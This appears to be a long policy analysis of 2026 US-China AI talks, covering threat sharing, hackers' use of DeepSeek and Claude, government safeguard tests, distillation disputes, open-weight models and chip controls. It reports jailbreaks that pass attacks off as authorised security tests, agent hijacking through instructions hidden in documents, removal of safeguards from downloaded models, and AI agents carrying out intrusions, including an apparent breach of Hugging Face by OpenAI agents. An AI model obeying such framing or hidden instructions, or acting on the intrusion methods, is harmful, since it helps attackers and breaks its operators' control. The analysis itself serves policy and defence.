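Chinese law makes it risky to share information about software flaws. Since September 2021, companies that make software and network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Western security specialists worry that the state's hackers can exploit a flaw before the manufacturer repairs it. In 2022 Microsoft linked this rule to Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws.

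The duty to report does not clearly cover flaws that a Chinese laboratory finds in someone else's software, but the ministry expects to be told about those too. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component used in software worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

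The same Chinese rules also forbid people to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory could tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but it could not lawfully send the details to Anthropic. It would be freer to share other information, such as the internet addresses a criminal group uses.

Chinese laboratories also have reason to be cautious about the American system. The June order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA, an intelligence agency, when forming the clearinghouse for flaws. The US government also has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it for its own use.

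American competition law discourages rivals from exchanging commercially sensitive information, so the Frontier Model Forum had to set up legal safeguards before its members could share candidly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share indicators of cyber threats. The act's definitions exclude foreign powers, so an American laboratory could not count on the same protection if it shared indicators with the Chinese government or a company under its control. In July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that Congress had authorised the act's core provisions only until 30 September, ten days after the New York meeting.

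An exchange is still possible despite these obstacles, but it would be easier to arrange if it covered criminals' accounts, addresses and methods and left out unrepaired flaws. Those flaws, however, were the main reason Mythos had alarmed both governments.

### Open-weight models

Self-policing works only where a laboratory can see how people use its model. The maker of an open-weight model can monitor customers who use it through the maker's own website, but not people who run their own copies, so it cannot spot their misuse, cut off their access or update their filters. This matters especially for China, whose leading laboratories release many of their best models with open weights. Before the meeting, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he expected the discussions to cover both open and closed models, but he did not say how laboratories could police the open ones.

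Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests that the United States could require cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open-weight models only if the models had passed American safety tests, and that China might adopt a similar system. This would keep some dangerous models off the most convenient sites. But it would require compulsory rules, which the administration was trying to avoid, and it would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The laboratories could also agree to test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights. That is more practical than monitoring how people use the model afterwards, but it is not the same as agreeing to share information about threats as they appear.

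### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In May, Chen reported that some analysts wanted Trump and Xi to commit to reducing malicious activity that uses AI. Their model was a voluntary understanding on hacking that Washington and Beijing reached in 2015.

President Barack Obama and Xi reached that understanding in Washington in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. That promise did not cover ordinary espionage, such as stealing a government's files. They also promised to respond to each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, and set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline.

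Early evidence on whether China kept its word was mixed. In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement. In June 2016 another security company, FireEye, found that break-ins by groups it believed to be in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, so the understanding cannot have started it, though it may have reinforced it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014.

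The two governments reaffirmed the commitments in October 2017, during Trump's first year in office. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well outside the terms of the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft from companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security.

By then, the ministry's hackers, who were generally more skilled and harder to detect, had taken over much of the work from the military. The two countries were also in a trade war, so Beijing had less reason to protect the relationship. The wording was also open to dispute, because a government can say that it stole a jet engine design for national security rather than to help a manufacturer.

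The 2015 understanding had two advantages that the self-policing proposal lacked. Before Xi's visit, the Obama administration had signaled that it was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking, which gave Beijing a reason to make concessions. Reuters' source mentioned no comparable threat behind the 2026 proposal. Outsiders could also check the results in 2015, because security companies could count break-ins on their customers' networks. A laboratory's records of how people misuse its model are private. If a laboratory shared no warnings for six months, the others could not tell whether it had found no attackers, had not looked for them, or had withheld what it found.

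## Reports that hackers use Chinese models with weak safeguards

While the two governments were preparing to meet in New York, several security companies published reports that hackers were using AI models, including Chinese ones with weak safeguards. Most came out in July and August 2026. The reports mattered for the American proposals because threat sharing between laboratories is least likely to catch hackers who choose models with weak safeguards or run their own copies.

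### What the security companies found

TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that researches cyber threats, made the broadest claim. It found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and write advanced malicious software, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), published in late August. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the hackers had used, but said that DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform well and users can customise them. AI did not necessarily cause the increase in attacks, because the groups may also have hired more people or received more assignments.

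Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described a single hacker in much more detail on 30 July. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, identifies the hacker as a Chinese-speaking person in Zhuhai, in southern China, who uses two aliases. Unit 42 drew on the person's public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and called them "opportunistic". The hacker had connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source program that turns a model into an agent. In a session on 5 May, the agent looked for weak points and tried to break in on its own, but the targets' settings blocked its attempts. Working by hand, the hacker took data from at least one system but did not gain full control of any intended target. The targets were in three countries, including China, which makes it less likely that the hacker was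 working for the Chinese state.

In June another company, Hunt.io, found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held the hackers' logs and code stolen from victims. The logs showed that the hackers used both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code to look for ways around defences, rework attack code and write fake web pages, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan, and targeted organisations in Taiwan and financial companies in Europe, Australia and Asia.

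The most automated attack targeted Taiwan's government. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the Israeli company Dream found that up to eight AI agents had worked on it for four days in early July. They mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by falsely describing the work as an authorised security test. Dream could not determine which model they used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems but did not say who was responsible.

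After the New York talks, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, said the attacker had used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The evidence about which models hackers used is strongest in the Unit 42 and Hunt.io cases, where researchers could examine the hackers' tools or logs. TeamT5's claim covers far more attacks, but its researchers often could not confirm the model.

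### Why a hacker might choose DeepSeek

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". When a model refuses less, hackers have less need to disguise their requests and run less risk of losing an account halfway through an operation. Li also pointed to DeepSeek's low cost. Price matters more for agents than for a person typing questions, because an agent may send a model thousands of requests in a single attack.

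According to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), hackers preferred DeepSeek to Kimi K3, a more capable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because DeepSeek had looser protections against misuse.

Hackers who run a downloaded copy of an open-weight model also escape the developer's monitoring. They can alter the model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. The House committee estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing for a recent Chinese model. Hackers who use DeepSeek's online service have less privacy, since the company could in principle examine the records. But Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of their products, so outside investigators may learn little even when records exist.

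### Tests of the safeguards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for frontier models, published its first comparison of DeepSeek with American models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

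CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models. In June 2026, a think-tank report covered by The Washington Times (2026) still cited this figure in describing the dangers of Chinese AI. But hijacking mainly endangers the person using the agent, so the 94% figure is better evidence of whether DeepSeek would help a hacker.

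CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), gave more mixed results in July 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

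However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks with no openly malicious purpose. In each task, the model had to turn a known, already repaired flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, and it could exchange up to 300 messages. Security researchers do the same work legitimately, so a developer cannot block all of it. But a hacker could get this help from GLM-5.2 by leaving out the reason for the request.

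CAISI tested the American models and GLM-5.2 under somewhat different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the safeguards built into the model. That setup is right for judging what a hacker could do with a downloaded copy, but it may understate the protection on Z.ai's own website, which CAISI did not test. CAISI also did not try to strip out the model's safeguards, so it regards its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

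In tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or break into networks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). That makes it harder to explain hackers' preference for DeepSeek by weak safeguards alone, and price may have mattered as much.

*DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping* (Pérez Izquierdo, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which Claude and OpenAI's Codex refused offensive tasks that DeepSeek carried out. It does not name the testers, so the result deserves less weight than CAISI's.

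### How capable the Chinese models are

Weak safeguards are of little use to a hacker if the model can't carry out an attack. In their July assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested several models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. The testers also measured the American models' abilities with the companies' filters switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have.

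Chinese models were quickly catching up with American ones at hacking. UK AISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at narrow hacking tasks as an Anthropic model released in February. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on a test of building attacks, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

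The security company Irregular later ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The tests measured the model's ability to carry out attacks, not how often it would refuse a malicious request.

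### Misuse of American models

Hackers have also used well-guarded American models. In the best-known case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used Claude Code in an espionage campaign. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude sometimes slowed them down by inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

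The attackers got past Claude's safeguards with the same kind of lie that worked on the unidentified model in Taiwan. American and Chinese models share this weakness because a model usually cannot check who its user is or whether a network's owner has agreed to a test.

Anthropic disclosed another case days before the New York talks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and found several in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the people involved as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province.

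Anthropic could see the requests in each of these cases. For this reason, the number of published cases is also a misleading measure of which country's models hackers misuse more. American companies look for misuse of their own models and publish some of what they find. Misuse of a downloaded Chinese model becomes known only when someone else notices it, for example because the hackers left their logs on a server that researchers could read.

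### Replies from China

Beijing routinely denies that it conducts cyberattacks. Its most prominent statement on AI and hacking that month was a mid-September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen named two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that threatened China's critical infrastructure, Martin reports. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss how China's own hackers use AI.

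Wei (2026), a commentator in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, defends open models more directly in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, arguing that closed models are not inherently safer. His example is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, in which a Chinese model helped the defenders. Defenders do benefit from models they can run themselves, because they can examine malicious code without a provider's filters blocking the work and without sending confidential files to another company. But attackers have the same freedom, so the example does not settle whether open release does more good than harm.

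Z.ai took some precautions with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also added safeguards against malicious requests and restricted the most sensitive features to approved security companies. It then released the weights under a licence letting anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave Z.ai's security partners time to test the model, but after that Z.ai could no longer enforce its restrictions on copies run by other people.

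### Whether weak safeguards made new attacks possible

The public evidence suggests that models with weak safeguards made attacks cheaper and faster, but it does not show that any attack would have failed if the hackers had been limited to models with strong safeguards. The hackers Hunt.io discovered used Claude alongside DeepSeek, so they could evidently get help from a model with stronger safeguards. In the Unit 42 case, the hacker's own work achieved more than the DeepSeek agent did alone.

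Chinese state hackers were also breaking into important networks before they had AI agents. In August the US Justice Department seized the web domains of a hacking group employed by a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and military. According to Lee, the group had operated since 2018 with human-built scanning tools and broke into US Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024. Hackers with these skills and resources do not need DeepSeek to succeed, although it may let them attack more targets.

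Attacks that take less work are still a serious problem, because a group that can attack twice as many organisations with the same staff will probably breach more of them. However, there was little sign of such an increase worldwide. Martin wrote in mid-September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but that attacks had not risen in proportion. TeamT5's finding could still be right, because it concerns only groups affiliated with the Chinese state.

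Unskilled attackers are the most likely to gain an ability they previously lacked. The South Korean bank breaches could be an example if investigators show that the attacker depended on the DeepSeek-powered tool and could not have got the same help from a better-guarded model. Weak safeguards will also matter more as open-weight models improve. In 2025, a hacker who chose DeepSeek over a leading American model was using a considerably less capable model, but by the autumn of 2026 GLM-5.3 had made that gap much smaller.

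### How Washington used the reports

Before the New York talks, American officials worried more about what Chinese models might soon be able to do than about the DeepSeek cases. Chen's source said Washington was concerned about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos. TeamT5's findings were about hackers who were already getting results with less capable models.

In a joint report in November, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party made the hacking reports part of a wider case against Chinese AI. They described the South Korean breaches as "an early warning" and cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They used this evidence to support proposals for more sharing of threat information, an American alternative to the cheap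 Chinese models and limits on their use. The chairs had a good case that dangerous abilities were spreading in models without reliable safeguards. But an American company that stopped using DeepSeek would still be exposed to hackers who had kept their copies.

Bessent drew a different conclusion on 20 November, the date of the House report, after returning from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. He said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead helps if defenders get the better models first and use them to repair flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. But it does not strengthen the safeguards on models that hackers have already downloaded, and hackers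 can still break into organisations that are slow to make repairs.

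## Disputes over distillation, open-weight models and chips

Bessent wanted to keep the American lead in AI, which put Washington at odds with Beijing over three issues: Chinese companies' training of models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), their release of open-weight models that anyone can download, and their access to the American chips they need. These are commercial disputes, but they also matter for safety because each affects how fast dangerous capabilities spread and who can control them.

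### Distillation

In distillation, developers use a powerful "teacher" model to produce training material for a weaker "student". They send the teacher a large set of questions, save its answers, throw out the bad ones and train the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that it becomes more likely to answer similar questions as the teacher would. If the saved answers include the teacher's working, the student can also learn some of its ways of reasoning. Developers can do this with an ordinary paid account and do not need the teacher's parameters.

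Distillation can work with little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. Reuters described the case in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Beijing encourages the technique to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

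Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about permission and scale. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's restrict this without its consent. Washington also worries about who benefits. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

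#### The accusation against Moonshot AI

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3. Chen later wrongly dated the accusation to June, before Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3, according to Chow (2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, nonetheless called the alleged distillation a "heist".

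Several AI researchers objected the next day, calling the accusation political or reckless and pointing out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, noted that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be "Guinness World Record stuff". China also rejected the charge and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

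Xian's argument is strong against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but weaker against the claim that it used some of Fable's answers to refine K3. Developers train a large model for months on general text, then refine it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Two weeks is far too short for the first stage, but a company could add a batch of Fable's answers near the end of the second. The argument also assumes that Moonshot had no access to Fable before 1 July.

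#### The advisory of 8 September

On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, the US government widened its accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had drawn billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American frontier models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also repeat the charge against Moonshot, writing that it took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3.

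The advisory explains why laboratories find this traffic hard to spot. According to the agencies, the companies hide it in several ways:

- They buy access through cloud providers and resellers, some of which automatically obscure details about the customer.
- They use "transfer stations", a grey market of relay services that get around American companies' geographic restrictions.
- They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.
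- When a laboratory blocks one route, their software switches to another.

A laboratory that examines a single account sees only a fraction of a distiller's traffic, and that fraction may resemble the work of a busy software company. The agencies advise laboratories to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately and subscriptions with implausibly heavy use, and to share information with cloud providers and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful. But they write that the Chinese companies check the quality of answers to catch such countermeasures. A laboratory that suspects the wrong account would also give an honest customer worse answers.

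A laboratory that catches a suspicious account still cannot see what the account's owner did with the answers. It might notice that a Chinese model writes like Claude, or calls itself Claude when asked who made it. That is weak evidence of distillation, because the public web now contains so much text from American models that a model trained on it can pick up the same habits even if its developer never opened an account.

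Some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent, though the agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. If the agencies meant later versions of V3, their dates are wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot exploited, although OpenAI offers it free under a licence that allows almost any use. These problems do not clear the companies, but they are a reason to treat the advisory as a statement of what the agencies believe and to give its specific claims less weight than those Reuters took from the developers' own papers.

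#### How China answered

Beijing replied publicly the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning asked Washington to stop "smearing China" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards.

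The comparison has some merit, but DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation of their own models.

Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. That offer will have little effect until the two sides agree on what counts as theft. If nobody owns a model's output, an American laboratory may only be able to sue for breach of contract, against a customer who used a false name.

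The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The same US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view seems closer to the truth. The documents Reuters collected show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of any model's ability came from it. Distillation also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires advanced computing power. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot would have had to pay to train a model that size however many of Fable's answers it collected.

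Washington wanted to bring up distillation at the September talks, according to Chen's source, but it is unclear whether Bessent did. The remarks by negotiators reported after the meeting in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) do not mention distillation.

### Open-weight models

Moonshot released K3 with open weights, so the dispute over distillation overlaps with the one over open models. If K3 did learn from Fable, anyone can now copy files containing skills that Anthropic sells through accounts it can monitor and close. K3 is far too big for a home computer, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines to run it.

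American politicians complain about dependence on Chinese models as well as their misuse by hackers. In their report of 20 November, the two House committee chairs pointed to American companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

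The evidence that companies are adopting these models is better than the evidence that adoption has harmed them. A downloaded model runs on the user's own servers and, unlike DeepSeek's website, does not need to send data to its developer. Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry, because a developer can train a model to write insecure code in response to a particular cue, which a buyer may never find in testing. This is a good reason for caution in a power station or a defence contract, but less so in a food-delivery app.

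Members of Congress had already proposed both broader and narrower restrictions. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. That June, members of both parties proposed a ban on federal agencies using AI from China and other adversaries. Limits on government purchasing are much easier to enforce, because an agency can inspect what its contractors use. A general ban would have to be enforced on thousands of private computers that already hold the files, and American start-ups would lose some of their cheapest tools while their foreign competitors kept them.

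China presents open release as a public good. In its September statement, the commerce ministry stressed that Chinese open models are available to companies everywhere, including American ones. That same month the foreign ministry, as quoted by Curi and Caputo, called for the "open and inclusive development of AI". But Beijing has reportedly also considered limiting foreign access to its strongest models. Such limits would ease one American worry by preventing criminals abroad from downloading the most dangerous models, but they would also prevent American defenders from examining them, much as lack of access to Mythos had left Chinese banks unable to test their own systems.

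On 16 September, Bessent predicted that the New York discussions would cover both open and closed models, but the American negotiators' public remarks afterwards do not show whether they did. In the same statement, he said he wanted to avoid the "bifurcation of our two systems". That aim is hard to reconcile with the restrictions Congress is discussing, because shutting Chinese models out of much of the American economy would push the two countries towards separate systems.

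### Chips

Since October 2022, US export controls on China have mainly covered advanced AI chips and the equipment Chinese manufacturers would need to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. It restricts AI chips mainly by computing performance. Sellers need a licence to export chips above set performance thresholds to China, and they are unlikely to get one.

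In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which export rules had until then kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers. In the November 2026 interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said the H200, which Reuters describes as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, and that they were "probably many years behind".

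The United States complains that Chinese companies evade the controls. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, he also alleged that it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Nvidia disagreed. China's commerce ministry answers that the United States wants a "computing power monopoly" and is holding back other countries' development.

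Distillation makes US chip controls less effective. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query. An American model, running on chips the Chinese team cannot buy, solves a hard problem once, and the team uses the solution repeatedly to train its own system. Washington's efforts against distillation and its chip controls are therefore parts of the same policy, and Beijing has reason to see them that way.

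Greer, an American negotiator, said that the New York talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, Stanciuc reported. No American negotiator is on record as excluding either of the other two disputes. Stanciuc described the chip controls as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The few orders for the H200 suggest that further sales of older chips would not satisfy China. It would want the best chips or the equipment to make them, which Washington is least willing to sell.

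#### The November rule on remote access

Until November the controls had a large gap. They applied when a chip crossed a border, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without importing it. The administration moved to close this gap in mid-November (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

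The new rule targets companies headquartered in "countries of concern", wherever the computers they use are located. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who their customers are and who owns or controls them. Sellers also need new licences to supply advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licences.

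The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department acted too late against the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

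The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's Treasury was therefore leading the safety talks with China while tightening the chip controls.

### Whether safety talks can be kept apart from the disputes

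Arguably, the two governments cannot get far on safety while these disputes continue. The argument is strongest where an agreement would depend on companies. The American idea of laboratories sharing warnings about cyberattacks would require the participation of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the September advisory accuses all four of malicious conduct. American laboratories that are working together to catch these companies would find it awkward to send them confidential warnings.

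Chinese retaliation is another danger. China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation, and an official dialogue on AI would be easy to suspend. Concern for diplomacy could also hold back American enforcement. If Trump was right about Lutnick's motives, the wish for good relations with Beijing had already delayed it, so people who favour strict controls have a reason to distrust the talks.

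The opposite view is that the two sides can meet only because chips are kept out of the safety talks. If chips were on the agenda, every safety proposal would become something to trade. China could withhold incident reports until it got better chips, and Congress would attack any agreement as a concession. The Geneva talks of 2024 went badly partly because, in Carnegie's account, the Chinese delegation had come to discuss export controls. Separation also has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States signed arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union while it and its allies strictly limited sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

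The events of 2026 mostly support this second view, at least as it applies to meetings. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI in the same statement, and Vice Premier He came to New York eleven days later. The remote-access rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, but he and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week. Afterwards, Bessent said competition would not affect what the two leaders had agreed there about military AI.

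Attending a meeting requires little of either government, however, and some disputes are much easier than others to keep separate from safety talks. A government can report a runaway AI agent to a rival whether or not it can buy the rival's chips. Distillation is harder to set aside because it damages relations between the laboratories whose knowledge both governments need. Open-weight release cannot be set aside at all, since whether to publish a powerful model is itself a safety decision. If Washington asked for tests that a model must pass before its developer releases the weights, much of the burden would fall on Chinese companies, and Beijing would ask for something in return, probably chips.

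## What Beijing wanted and how it responded

The Chinese government never published a list of what it wanted from the AI talks. Anyone trying to work out its aims has to use three kinds of evidence:

- Official statements, such as Xi's speeches and the foreign ministry's answers at press briefings, show what Beijing was willing to say in public. Most are general, and few mention the talks.
- Reports from unnamed sources, mainly by Reuters, come closest to the negotiations, but outsiders cannot check them.
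- Commentary in state or state-linked media appears within limits set by the Communist Party, but a columnist's opinion is not government policy, and officials can disown it.

### Reported priorities

The best-known list of Beijing's priorities is the informed judgement of outside analysts, not a leak. In July, *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) reported that analysts had named three subjects: Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. All three concern what the United States would do, whereas the American proposals would have placed requirements on Chinese laboratories.

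Chen does not report what Beijing wanted to settle about Mythos. In April, Anthropic's staff had turned down a Chinese request for access, so Chinese negotiators might have asked again on behalf of banks and telecoms companies that needed to find weaknesses in their own systems. They might also have wanted advance warning of similar models, or an assurance about how the American government would use them.

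Beijing was interested in future releases because reviews of new American models were voluntary and, according to Singer, it doubted that US regulation was strict enough. An American agent that escaped its developer's control could damage Chinese networks, whatever rules China enforced at home.

Beijing was worried that Chinese open-weight models would lose users. According to Chen, Axios had reported that Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese models. Yet Chinese authorities were also considering limits on foreign access to the country's most powerful models. The two positions are compatible, because a government can want to decide which models leave the country and still object when another government restricts the rest.

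The evidence from unnamed sources is thinner, but it comes from people closer to the talks. One of them told Chen in July that Beijing wanted "real engagement and technical discussions" instead of political talks. That would have been a change from Geneva. But this is one person's account, and Beijing then chose He Lifeng, a trade negotiator, to lead its side.

The sourcing had improved by September. Three people told Chen that Chinese officials had often stressed the talks' importance in preparatory meetings and saw them as "a major deliverable" of the leaders' summit. This is the strongest evidence that Beijing wanted the talks to happen. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing wanted from them, since a government can secure an achievement to announce at a summit without settling any technical question.

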